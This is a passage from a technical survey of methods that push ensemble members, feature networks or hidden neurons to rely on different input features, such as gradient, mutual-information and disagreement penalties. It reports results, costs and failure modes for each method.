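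The choice of Σ addresses the cosine penalty's weakness on images, where gradients can become orthogonal in meaningless directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training images vary and the variance along each. FoRDE-PCA weights each direction by its variance, so a difference along a direction with variance 4 counts 400 times as much as the same difference along a direction with variance 0.01. Because the gradients have a fixed length, members that differ more in the high-variance directions must also depend more on those directions and less on the others.

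Trinh and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on ordinary images and on versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.8 | 54.3 | 96.3 | 78.1 |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 81.9 | 54.4 | 96.4 | 78.2 |
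| FoRDE, equal directions | 82.1 | 54.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| FoRDE-PCA | 81.4 | 56.1 | 96.1 | 80.5 |
| FoRDE, mixture of the two | 82.1 | 55.3 | 96.4 | 79.1 |

FoRDE-PCA beat plain ensembles by about two percentage points on corrupted images but did slightly worse on clean ones. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the gain on corrupted images was only 0.4 points. Neither the squared-cosine penalty nor FoRDE with equally weighted directions did noticeably better than plain ensembles on corrupted images. Making gradients differ therefore helped noticeably only when the method also favoured directions in which the data vary.

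The preference for those directions does not seem to explain the whole gain. When Trinh and colleagues gave plain ensembles a similar preference through a prior on the first layer's weights, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 rose from 78.1% to 78.7%, still well short of 80.5%. The prior is not an exact substitute, since it acts on only one layer, but the result suggests that the preference and the repulsion work better together than separately.

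FoRDE takes about three times as long to train as a plain ensemble. In one test, each pass through the data took 101 seconds instead of 31. Training ten FoRDE members therefore takes about as much computation as training 30 plain ones. With a different network design, ten FoRDE members predicted corrupted images as well as or better than 30 plain members, judged by the probability given to the correct class, and they also need less computation to run once trained. Plain ensembles did better on clean images. These tests damage images without reversing what any feature means, so they do not show whether the members would still predict well after losing a spurious feature.

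### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how strongly a network's output for the correct class responds to each pixel. In Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, the map is simply the input gradient, so penalising similar maps is another form of gradient penalty. For maps s₁, …, s_M, the penalty is

L_SMD = log Σ_{m<l} exp(cos(sₘ, s_l)).

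The exponential puts the most pressure on the most similar pairs. If three pairs have cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first receives 53% of the pressure and the others 24% each. The squared cosine would push the first pair nine times as hard as either of the others, because its pressure falls to zero at a right angle. The saliency penalty, by contrast, keeps pushing orthogonal maps towards opposite directions.

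Bogun and colleagues contrast their method with the earlier gradient alignment loss, which puts the gradients of each member's prediction loss into the same formula. The two penalties are identical if the saliency map is the gradient of the probability p of the correct class. The gradient of the loss −log p is −∇p/p, and the factor −1/p cancels when the cosine compares two members. The penalties differ only if the saliency map uses the raw score before it becomes a probability.

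The method needs no extra data. Bogun and colleagues set its strength λ to 1 after finding that values from 0.5 to 2 worked well. With the method, three small networks took about 18 minutes to train on handwritten digits, compared with 4 minutes for a plain ensemble. Bogun and colleagues intended it as a defence against adversarial attacks, and they did not test whether the members use different features when the data contain a spurious feature.

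### Hidden features

A network's hidden layers turn the input into intermediate features before the final layer makes a prediction. Rame and Cord's method, DICE, trains members to make the same prediction from hidden features that carry different information.

Ensemble members that all predict well cannot have completely independent features. With two equally common classes, features that each determine the label must share at least ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of mutual information. A penalty on all shared information would therefore work against accuracy. DICE instead penalises the information that two members' features Z₁ and Z₂ share once the label Y is known, written I(Z₁; Z₂ | Y). For example, if two members both encode a stray background detail in one dog photograph, the label "dog" does not account for that overlap, so DICE penalises it.

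To estimate this quantity, DICE trains an extra network, called a discriminator, on pairs of features. Some pairs come from two members looking at the same image, and others come from two members looking at different images of the same class. The discriminator outputs the probability w that a pair came from one image. If it is as good as possible, the average of log(w/(1 − w)) over the same-image pairs equals the conditional mutual information. The members train to reduce this average while the discriminator trains to tell the pairs apart. The full loss is

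L = Σᵢ Cᵢ + δ/(M − 1) Σ_{i<j} E[log(w/(1 − w))],

where E averages over same-image pairs and δ sets the strength. Each Cᵢ combines member i's prediction loss with a "bottleneck" that adds noise to the features and pulls them towards an average for their class.

On CIFAR-100, five networks trained with DICE matched seven trained independently. In a four-member ensemble with shared early layers, accuracy was 76.7% with ordinary training, 77.0% with the bottleneck alone, 77.3% with a penalty on all shared information and 77.5% with DICE. The final gain, from conditioning on the label, is about the size of the variation between runs, so the results support conditioning less strongly than the argument for it does. Training was unstable without the bottleneck, and the number of pairs of members grows with the square of the ensemble's size.

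Conditioning on the label also means that the penalty can miss members relying on the same feature. Suppose two input features both equal the label on all training data. Once the label is known, neither feature varies, so two members that both use the first feature share no further information and incur no penalty. The same could happen with the digit-and-photograph images. Two members that use the digit might share information about handwriting style, but they could remove the penalty by discarding that information and still both ignore the photograph. DICE only penalises shared information that varies within a class, so it has little effect on the hardest spurious features, which hardly vary within a class.

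Rame and Cord found that a simpler penalty, which increased the ordinary distances between members' hidden features, made performance worse because such distances change when a feature is merely relabelled or flipped in sign. Mutual information is unaffected by these changes.

### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Ensemble members that agree on the training data may disagree on other data, and a penalty can encourage them to do so. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background would agree on all of these photographs but disagree about a cow in the desert. Detecting that disagreement doesn't require a label for the desert photograph.

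Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, built a method called DivDis on this idea. It uses one network with several final parts, called heads, which act as the members. All heads learn the labelled data, while a penalty compares their predictions on unlabelled inputs from the setting of use. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree completely while using the same features. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information between the heads' predicted labels ŷᵢ:

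L = Σᵢ Lᵢ + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ)‖p(y)).

Lᵢ is head i's prediction loss on the labelled data. The last term keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to an expected mix p(y). Without it, a head could give every unlabelled input the same label, which would carry no information about the other heads' answers. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as usual because the network processes both a labelled and an unlabelled batch.

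Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with two heads on bird photographs in which every training image of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. They used a few labels to choose the better head, which reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. A plain ensemble reached 34.8%, and their own implementation of Teney's gradient penalty reached 33.4%. Applying the same selection step to a plain ensemble gave only 36.0%, so the gain came mainly from the training. However, the comparison favours DivDis, because only DivDis was trained on unlabelled images with mixed combinations of bird and background.

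DivDis also exceeded 75% on the digit-and-photograph task, where ordinary training did no better than chance. On tumour images from a new hospital it reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best rival that also used unlabelled data. It did less well on a celebrity-photograph benchmark, with 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1% there when its settings were tuned with group labels, but 40.6% when they were tuned without them.

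A closely related method, D-BAT, comes from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). It trains members one after another and rewards disagreement directly. If ŷ is the class that one member predicts for an unlabelled input, and the two members give it probabilities p and q, the penalty is

−log[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

The penalty is 1.71 when p and q are both 0.9, and 0.20 when p stays at 0.9 but q is 0.1. Unlike the DivDis penalty, this one is lowest when the members always disagree.

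That difference affects which unlabelled data each method needs. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and let r be the share of unlabelled inputs on which two features point to different labels. Two heads that use one feature each have mutual information

I = ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

When the two heads use different features, the mutual information between their predictions is zero at r = 0.5, so DivDis works best when the features agree on half the inputs. At r = 1 the heads make exactly opposite predictions and the mutual information returns to its maximum of 0.69, so DivDis would penalise this desired pair as heavily as two identical heads. D-BAT rewards the pair most at r = 1. At r = 0 the features always agree, so neither method can reward members for using different features.

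This may explain some of the results in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which studied both methods. Performance was highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. Each method worked best with a different kind of unlabelled data and could do much worse with other kinds, and adding more members did not solve the problem. *Agree to Disagree* describes another failure, which can occur when the unlabelled images are easy to tell from the training images. Members can then learn to recognise which set an image came from and disagree only on the unlabelled set, which satisfies the penalty without using different features of the object.

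### Disagreement without a second dataset

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted D-BAT to ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million labelled photographs, where a suitable unlabelled set is hard to find. Their method asks members to disagree on difficult training examples instead. It multiplies D-BAT's penalty on example n by

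αₙ = ℓₙ / ℓ̄²,

where ℓₙ is the ensemble's loss on the example and ℓ̄ is the average loss in the batch. An example with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 early in training, when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 later, when the average has fallen to 0.5. The penalty therefore waits until the ensemble is good enough to identify hard examples.

Comparing every pair in a 50-member ensemble would take 1,225 comparisons per batch. Rubinstein and colleagues instead compare one random pair, and they train only the last two layers of a large pretrained network. Training on random pairs sometimes produced diversity even without the disagreement penalty, so the penalty may not account for all of the diversity.

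On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, averaging 50 members gave 50.6% accuracy. Independently trained members with varied training settings gave 42.5%, and members that differed only in their random seeds gave 38.8%. Smaller ensembles trained with DivDis and the original D-BAT penalty did no better than a single network, which scored 37.9%. When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best member of each five-member ensemble instead of averaging, varying the training settings often beat the specialised methods.

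Pushing disagreement too far ruined classification accuracy. One version, tuned to distinguish corrupted images from clean ones, did so better than any other ensemble in the comparison, but it classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. Its five members gave five different answers to practically every image, including clean ones.

Several newer methods alter training data to create inputs on which ensemble members should disagree. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) adds noise to training inputs and pushes members away from a fixed reference network on those noisy inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the images in each batch and trains the heads to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. *Diversify and Conquer*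 (2025) still uses unlabelled data, but encourages each head to develop its own bias towards it and treats inputs on which the heads conflict as likely outliers.

These methods mainly use disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than making members use different features. For example, a blurred photograph of a cow on grass still contains both the cow and the grass, but the heads could disagree about it just by detecting the blur. That would help to flag unfamiliar images without making any head use a neglected feature.

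### Choosing what to push apart

| Method | What the penalty reduces | Extra data | Cost | Difference it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation learning | Closeness of outputs on training data | None | Small, but members train together | Different errors |
| FoRDE (Trinh and colleagues) | Similarity of normalised input gradients | None | About 3 times the training time | Sensitivity to different input directions |
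| Saliency diversity (Bogun and colleagues) | Cosine between saliency maps | None | About 4.5 times the training time in one small test | Sensitivity to different pixels |
| DICE (Rame and Cord) | Information that hidden features share within a class | None | A discriminator and a comparison of every pair | Different details within a class |
| DivDis (Lee and colleagues) | Mutual information between predictions | Unlabelled inputs on which features agree about half the time | About twice the cost per step | Statistically independent answers |
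| D-BAT (*Agree to Disagree*) | Agreement between predictions | Unlabelled inputs on which features mostly conflict | Members train one after another | Opposite answers where features conflict |
| Scalable diversification (Rubinstein and colleagues) | Agreement on hard training examples | None | One random pair per batch | Different answers to difficult examples |

Prediction disagreement is the best choice when unlabelled data from where the model will be used contain inputs on which the features predict different labels. It directly targets the ambiguity about which feature to rely on, and it does not depend on how the input is represented. A practitioner can check a small sample by hand to confirm that such inputs exist and estimate how common they are, which helps in choosing between DivDis and D-BAT.

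Without such data, a gradient penalty is reasonable if the input coordinates are meaningful on their own, as standardised columns in a table usually are. Single pixels seldom are, and the results for FoRDE suggest weighting image directions by their variance. A penalty on hidden features suits inputs without useful coordinates, provided that the members' representations can be compared. For that, the members must share a feature extractor, or the measure must be unaffected by how each network arranges its features. A hidden-feature penalty is a poor choice when the suspected spurious feature is nearly constant within each class. If neither penalty is suitable, a plain ensemble with varied training settings is safer.

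## Spreading reliance within one network

The penalties described so far make whole networks differ from one another. The parts of a single network can also divide the input features among themselves. This is easiest to see in a neural additive model, which Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues introduced in *Neural Additive Models* (2020).

### One network per feature

A neural additive model gives every input feature its own small network, called a feature network, and adds up the outputs:

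F(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K).

The feature network f_k takes only x_k as input, and β is a constant. F is the prediction when the target is a number, and the log-odds when there are two labels. All the feature networks train together. Agarwal and colleagues built them with either three ordinary hidden layers or one layer of 1,024 units designed to fit sharp jumps. After training, they shifted each curve f_k to average zero over the training data and adjusted β to compensate.

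Because f_k takes a single number, a plot of it shows everything the network does. Anyone can reproduce a prediction by reading one height off each plot and adding them up, so the plots are a faithful explanation by construction. They can still mislead a reader about the world. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for AIDS lowers the predicted risk, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that AIDS protects patients. Doctors told Agarwal and colleagues that the curve is probably right, because AIDS is a less dangerous reason for admission than most others.

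A drawback of the additive model is that it cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. On California house prices, its root-mean-squared error was 0.56, compared with 0.73 for linear regression and 0.49 for an unrestricted network. On the intensive-care data, it was about as accurate as the unrestricted network.

A penalty on aligned input gradients would have no effect on this model. The input gradient of f₁ is (f₁′, 0, 0, …) and that of f₂ is (0, f₂′, 0, …), so the gradients are always orthogonal. Each feature network depends on a different feature, but training determines how much each network contributes.

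### When inputs carry the same information

Suppose again that two inputs are identical in the training data and the target equals their common value x. The additive model fits perfectly whenever f₁(x) + f₂(x) = x. Adding any function to f₁ and subtracting the same function from f₂ leaves every training prediction unchanged, so there are infinitely many solutions. Each solution has different plots of f₁ and f₂, and each set of plots describes its own model exactly.

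The choice between them matters once the inputs differ. The table gives the mean squared error when independent noise replaces one input. The inputs and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1.

| f₁ and f₂ | Effective number of features | Error if x₁ turns to noise | Error if x₂ turns to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁/2 and x₂/2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5x₁ and −4x₂ | 1.98 | 50 | 32 |

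If the two inputs are equally likely to fail, the model that divides its reliance evenly has half the average error of the model that uses x₁ alone. The third model is far worse than both, because its two large contributions cancel only while the inputs agree. Yet its effective number of features is almost 2, since that measure depends only on the relative sizes of the contributions. A practitioner should therefore also check whether the contributions are much larger than the predictions they add up to.

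Statisticians call the underlying problem concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines perfect concurvity as the case where some functions g_k, not all zero, add up to a constant on all the data. Adding those functions to any solution and adjusting β then gives another equally good solution.

This problem can occur even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose one input, z, follows a standard normal distribution and a second input is |z|. Their correlation is zero, but the feature network that receives z can compute |z| and duplicate the second input. Siems and colleagues also found the problem in a forecasting model that adds a daily cycle to a weekly one. Each cycle is a sum of waves, and the seventh wave of the weekly cycle repeats every 24 hours, so the weekly part can reproduce the daily part. With 400 waves in each, the two parts contained rapid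 oscillations that cancelled each other out.

This ambiguity affects one use Agarwal and colleagues propose for their model. When they trained it on reoffending data, the curve for race gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk. They suggest training the model with race included and then setting its curve to zero, because leaving race out of training would let correlated features take over its contribution. But those features can also take over part of the contribution when race is included, so setting the race curve to zero removes only the part that training happened to assign to it.

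### What the standard regularisers do to the division

Agarwal and colleagues train the model with the loss

L = E[ℓ(x, y) + (λ₁/K) Σ_k f_k(x_k)²] + λ₂ γ(θ),

where ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss. The second term is the output penalty, which keeps each contribution near zero unless the data justify it. The last is weight decay, with γ(θ) the average squared size of the weights in a feature network. Two more regularisers work by random deletion: dropout removes hidden units inside each feature network, and feature dropout removes whole feature networks.

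For two identical inputs, the output penalty is lowest when they contribute equally. Where the target is 1, contributions of ½ and ½ have squares that sum to ½, while the squares of 1 and 0 sum to 1. The penalty also strongly discourages contributions that cancel, since the squares of 5 and −4 sum to 41.

Weight decay favours equal shares when each feature network is a single weight, as in the linear models discussed earlier, but depth can reverse this. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, and therefore four layers of weights, multiplying all the weights by α and adjusting the constant terms to match multiplies the output by α⁴ but the sum of squared weights by α². If weight decay ignores the constant terms, halving the output therefore reduces the penalty by just 29%. Two such networks that each produce half the output incur 1.41 times the penalty of one that produces all of it, so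 weight decay favours concentration. With one hidden layer, the penalties are equal. The effect was probably weak in practice, since the tuned value of λ₂ was below 0.0001 on all five datasets.

Dropout inside a feature network mainly smooths its curve. Deleting hidden units also adds noise to the network's output, and this noise partly averages out when two networks share a contribution, so dropout mildly favours sharing.

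Feature dropout directly targets how the prediction is divided between feature networks. Suppose the target is 1 and exactly one of two feature networks is dropped at a training step. If f₁ outputs 1 and f₂ outputs 0, the squared error is 1 when f₁ is dropped and 0 when f₂ is dropped, an average of ½. If each outputs ½, the squared error is ¼ whichever one is dropped. Equal shares therefore give the lowest average error, and the effective number of features is 2.

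Agarwal and colleagues say they included feature dropout to spread contributions across correlated inputs, but they do not measure whether it does. They tuned the rate to zero on four of the five datasets and to 0.05 on the fifth, the reoffending data. These rates are little evidence of whether feature dropout spreads reliance, because the tuning was for accuracy on data like the training data, which spreading reliance does not improve. Someone who wants to spread reliance has to choose the rate for that purpose, for example by testing how much accuracy the model loses when one of two correlated inputs is randomised.

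### Penalising correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the division the other way. It is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of feature networks, taken over all pairs:

R = 2/(K(K − 1)) Σ_{i<j} |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))|.

The full loss is the prediction loss plus λR. Training leaves out the penalty for the first 5% of steps, for stability. The correlations come from the current batch, so larger batches make them more accurate. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, but computing the penalty usually took less than a tenth as long as computing the model's predictions.

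With two identical inputs, equal shares give a correlation of 1, the worst possible value. To see which divisions remove the correlation, write any solution as f₁ = x/2 + q(x) and f₂ = x/2 − q(x). The covariance is

Cov(f₁, f₂) = Var(x)/4 − Var(q),

so the penalty vanishes when q has a quarter of the variance of x. If the feature networks are linear, q can only be x/2 or −x/2 (up to a constant). One network then does all the work while the other becomes constant, and the effective number of features falls to 1.

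More flexible networks can use other choices of q. If x follows a standard normal distribution, q(x) = (x² − 1)/√8 also has the right variance. The two resulting curves are uncorrelated, but each contains a parabola even though the target is a straight line. The parabolas cancel on the training data and would mislead anyone who read the plots.

Siems and colleagues prove that uncorrelated, non-constant curves cannot add up to a constant. If they did, the covariance of any one curve with the total would be zero, but it would also equal that curve's own variance, which is not zero. The proof does not guarantee a unique division. The curves x and 0, the curves 0 and x, and the two curves with parabolas all fit the data equally well with no correlation. Choosing among them requires a preference for simple functions.

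In their experiments, training usually ended close to the concentrated solution. With two identical inputs and no penalty, both feature networks followed the target. With the penalty, only one did, and which one depended on the random seed. The other was still not strictly constant, since a plot of the two outputs against each other showed a curved relationship. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only x₁ determined the target, the penalty usually selected x₁. When the inputs were independent, the penalty changed almost nothing, which is desirable because independent inputs leave nothing to disentangle.

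On the California house prices, the penalty lowered the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the test error by about 10%. The comparison used 60 random seeds with the penalty and 60 without. The contributions of the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but both were small with it. The curve for median income hardly changed.

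Siems and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes feature importance more consistent across seeds. That holds for most features, but they also report that the importances of strongly correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, split into two clusters, with a feature mattering a lot in some runs and hardly at all in others. A reader who sees plots from only one run could therefore be more confident about such a feature than is justified.

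An L1 penalty, which shrinks the contributions, also concentrates reliance, whether or not the features are correlated. Siems and colleagues compared it with the correlation penalty on synthetic data in which three of seven dependent features determined the target. Those three ranked highest under either penalty, but not in an unpenalised model. Only the correlation penalty reduced the correlations, from 0.22 to 0.03. On the house prices, the L1 penalty removed more features, flattened the peaks in the latitude curve that mark San Francisco and Los Angeles, and gave a larger test error.

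### Switching feature networks off

Bayesian methods concentrate reliance by another route. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, give each feature network d its own weight-decay strength λ_d and learn it from the training data. They do this by maximising an approximation to the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over all the weights that λ_d makes plausible. If θ_d holds the network's P weights and Σ_d describes the remaining uncertainty about them, setting the derivative to zero gives

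λ_d = (P − λ_d Tr Σ_d) / ‖θ_d‖².

The numerator is roughly the number of weights that the data determine, and the denominator is their squared size. A network with small weights can get a larger λ_d, which shrinks its weights further, until the network contributes almost nothing.

When two linear feature networks have identical inputs, the preference for keeping only one comes from the way Bouchiat and colleagues approximate the marginal likelihood, not from the marginal likelihood itself. Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, and the prior variance of that sum is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂. Two active networks can have the same total variance as one, in which case the exact marginal likelihood is the same for both arrangements. The approximation treats uncertainty about each feature network as independent of the others and includes a separate complexity penalty for every active network,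 so it penalises duplicates twice.

Their medical example fits the pattern. They trained the model to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 14,960 patients, including bicarbonate level and anion gap. Laboratories calculate the anion gap from the concentrations of bicarbonate and other substances in the blood. The original additive model used both features, while the Bayesian one ignored bicarbonate. The Bayesian model also predicted slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 79.6%, compared with 77.6% for the original.

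The shorter list is easier for a doctor reading the plots to use, but it does not show that bicarbonate is irrelevant. The model still depends on bicarbonate through the anion gap, so an error in the bicarbonate measurement would still affect the prediction. Removing a column removes reliance on a measurement only if no other column contains that measurement.

Whether to spread reliance across features or concentrate it depends on which failures are likely. If two sensors measure the same quantity and fail independently, feature dropout or an output penalty is a good choice, because each sensor's readings can partly make up for the loss of the other's. If both features come from the same sensor, spreading reliance gives little protection, and a penalty that keeps only one of them makes the explanation shorter.

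### Making hidden neurons specialise

Most networks mix all their inputs in the first layer, so they have no feature networks to balance. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TANGOS*, instead treat the neurons of a hidden layer as the parts that should differ. For a neuron with activation h_i(x), they take the attribution vector aⁱ(x), whose entries are the derivatives of h_i with respect to each input feature. Their regulariser is

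λ₁ L_spec + λ₂ L_orth,

with

L_spec = average of ‖aⁱ(x)‖₁ over examples and neurons,

L_orth = average of |aⁱ(x) · aʲ(x)| / (‖aⁱ(x)‖ ‖aʲ(x)‖) over examples and pairs of neurons.

The specialisation term L_spec sums the absolute values of the entries in each attribution vector, which pushes each neuron to depend on few features. The orthogonalisation term L_orth is the absolute cosine between two neurons' attributions, similar to the squared-cosine penalty on ensemble members. To save time, training compares 50 random pairs of neurons for each example.

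In the earlier example of two identical features, L_orth is zero for both the mixed pair of gradients, (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3), and the divided pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absolute entries sum to 4 for the mixed pair and 2 for the divided pair, so L_spec is lower when each neuron uses one feature. If the entries of each gradient must sum to 1, every other orthogonal pair has a total above 2.

Jeffares and colleagues compared TANGOS with other regularisers on 20 small tabular datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. The table gives the average rank by test error among eight options, where 1 is best. The options not shown are batch normalisation, noisy inputs and mixup, which trains on blends of examples.

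| Regulariser | Average rank, 10 regression datasets | Average rank, 10 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Dropout | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Weight decay | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| TANGOS | 1.9 | 1.7 |

TANGOS had a lower test error than dropout on 18 of the 20 datasets, and a lower error than weight decay on 16. Some gains were substantial. On a credit dataset, the loss was 0.369 with TANGOS, 0.402 with weight decay and 0.456 with dropout. Others were tiny, such as 0.069 against 0.070 on breast-cancer data. The error ranges overlapped on several datasets, although a paired test across datasets favoured TANGOS over weight decay for both regression (p = 0.006) and classification (p = 0.026). TANGOS also had an advantage in tuning, which covered six settings for TANGOS but three each for dropout and weight decay.

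No dataset in this comparison had more than 1,000 examples, but TANGOS still outperformed weight decay in a separate test on a dataset of about 416,000. Adding TANGOS to any of the other regularisers lowered the overall error. Dropout combined with TANGOS performed best in classification, which suggests that the two have different effects.

Measurements on a weather dataset support this. Compared with an unregularised network, dropout and weight decay both made the neurons' attributions overlap more, while TANGOS made them overlap less. The result for dropout makes sense, because any neuron may be dropped at any training step, so others must be able to do the same job. Feature dropout and ordinary dropout can therefore have opposite effects inside a network, since feature dropout spreads contributions across features while ordinary dropout creates neurons that use the same ones.

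Jeffares and colleagues also ran each term separately on six datasets. Orthogonalisation alone reduced the error on all six, while specialisation alone increased it on two. Combining the two gave the lowest error on five. On the credit data, orthogonalisation alone gave 94% of the full improvement.

The TANGOS paper attributes the gains to diversity among neurons, treating the last hidden layer as an ensemble. When the output weights sum to 1, the network's squared error equals the weighted average of the neurons' squared errors minus their diversity, the same identity behind negative correlation learning. On the weather data, TANGOS increased diversity, while the other regularisers mainly lowered the neurons' individual errors. But added diversity can just offset larger individual errors, so the test results are stronger evidence for TANGOS than this decomposition is.

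A network with specialised neurons may still not spread its reliance across features. The output weights could let one neuron dominate, just as one ensemble member can dominate an average. Neither term requires every useful feature to influence a neuron, and L_spec falls when the layer ignores one. All the reported tests used held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they measure ordinary accuracy and not whether TANGOS helps when a feature becomes unreliable.

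The specialisation term also has a loophole. Dividing every activation by ten and multiplying the output weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts L_spec to a tenth. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2023), in *WLD-Reg*, point out the same weakness in DeCov, an older penalty on the covariance between neurons' activations. Weight decay on the output layer limits this rescaling, which does not change the cosine in L_orth.

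WLD-Reg penalises pairs of neurons in the last hidden layer that have similar activations on the same inputs. A network could reduce this penalty by making all its activations large, so Laakom and colleagues add a second penalty on activation size. On CIFAR-100, their method lowered the error of a standard 50-layer image network by 1.25 to 1.44 percentage points.

However, the earlier pairs of test functions suggest that comparing activations is a poor way to divide features among neurons. If two inputs are identical and each neuron computes one of them, WLD-Reg would push the neurons apart even though they already use different features. Neurons that compute u and u² rely on the same features but could avoid most of the penalty. TANGOS handles both cases correctly because it compares gradients.

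## Training the ensemble and detecting false diversity

Even a penalty that compares gradients can fall close to zero while every member relies on the same feature, and the training log then looks the same as it would if they relied on different features. How easily this happens depends on choices the practitioner makes before training.

### Choices before training

Members can train one after another or all together. Sequential training depends heavily on what the first member learns. In the example with two identical features, ordinary training with weight decay gives the first member weights of (½, ½). The weights of any accurate second member also sum to 1, so its dot product with the first is ½ and the two cannot be orthogonal. The second member can bring the cosine close to zero only by growing large weights of opposite sign, such as (10.5, −9.5), which has a cosine of 0.05 with the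 first. *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* reports a similar failure of "find another explanation" when the first network already uses both features everywhere.

Sequential training can work when simplicity bias is strong, because if the first member uses only x₁, the second has to use x₂. But on the collages, each new network only moved to neighbouring pixels. Joint training is the better default because every member can still stop using a feature. The members need different starting weights, since identical members receive identical updates and stay identical.

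If the gradients are taken with respect to the output of a feature extractor that the members share, the extractor should stay fixed during training. Otherwise, it could learn two channels that both copy x₁, with member A using one and member B using the other. Their gradients with respect to the channels would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty would be zero even though both members depend only on x₁. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) warn of this in *Predicting is not Understanding* and keep their extractors frozen. Freezing prevents training from creating duplicate channels but doesn't remove existing ones.

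With two labels, the log-odds are a safer output to differentiate than the probability. Both give the same cosine in theory, but when members are confident, the constant of 0.000001 in the denominator of the squared cosine can make the probability version far too small. Suppose two members have the same log-odds gradient, of length 1, and both output log-odds of 5. Their probability gradients have a length of only 0.0066, so the computed squared cosine is about 0.002 instead of 1, and the penalty almost vanishes.

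With more than two labels, Teney and colleagues' 2021 method differentiates each member's top predicted score. If two members use the same feature but predict different labels at a training point, these gradients can point in opposite directions, which lowers the dot-product penalty. FoRDE avoids this by differentiating the correct label's score.

The activation function matters because training has to differentiate the input gradient a second time, with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

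F(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

the input gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the units that are switched on. A tiny change in bⱼ usually switches no unit on or off, so the penalty gives no signal for moving the points where units switch. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU that does give this signal. The 2018 experiments used softplus for the two-variable rules. For the eight-variable rules they used ReLU, with the learning rate cut tenfold for the penalised networks. The 2020 experiments of Ross and colleagues also used ReLU, so smoothness is helpful in principle but evidently not essential.

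*Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* recommends setting the penalty strength, λ, so that the penalty initially about equals the sum of the members' prediction losses. Two untrained binary classifiers have losses of about 0.69 each, and fully aligned gradients give a penalty of λ, so the rule suggests a λ of about 1.4. The paper's experiments all used 0.1. Untrained networks with many inputs may have nearly orthogonal gradients by chance, so measuring the alignment in a trained plain ensemble is more informative.

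Ross and colleagues tried 16 values of λ between 0.0001 and 10, with 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 members, and chose among them by AUC on validation data. In their tests under distribution shift, the validation data had shifted too. Validation data that resembles the training data gives little reason to prefer a diverse ensemble. If the loss sums over all pairs of members, the best λ also depends on the number of members, because each member has one partner in an ensemble of 2 and twelve in an ensemble of 13. Averaging over pairs removes most of this dependence.

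The useful number of members depends less on the number of input features than on the number of directions in which the data vary. In 2022, Teney and colleagues estimated the number of directions from the distances between neighbouring examples, and found about 24 for collages of 256 pixels and 12 for a set of hospital images described by 1,024 features. When an ensemble has too many members, some fail to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues suggest counting the members that do fit to measure how many solutions the data allow, but they leave testing this to future work.

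Most of the extra computation comes from the second derivatives, which a linear classifier doesn't need because its input gradient is its weight vector. An ensemble of 32 has 496 pairs but needs only 32 input gradients per example, and comparing them takes little computation. In 2021, Teney and colleagues ran every experiment on one laptop GPU. They trained all their classifiers on the same batches, which saved computation and made no difference to the results. Complete networks need much more computation, as FoRDE's threefold training time shows.

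### Inputs that never vary

Suppose a third input joins the two identical features and is always zero, like a border pixel that is black in every image. Members with weights (½, ½, K) and (½, ½, −K) both fit the data perfectly. Their dot product is

¼ + ¼ − K² = ½ − K²,

which is zero when K = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The gradients are then orthogonal, yet the members give identical outputs on every example.

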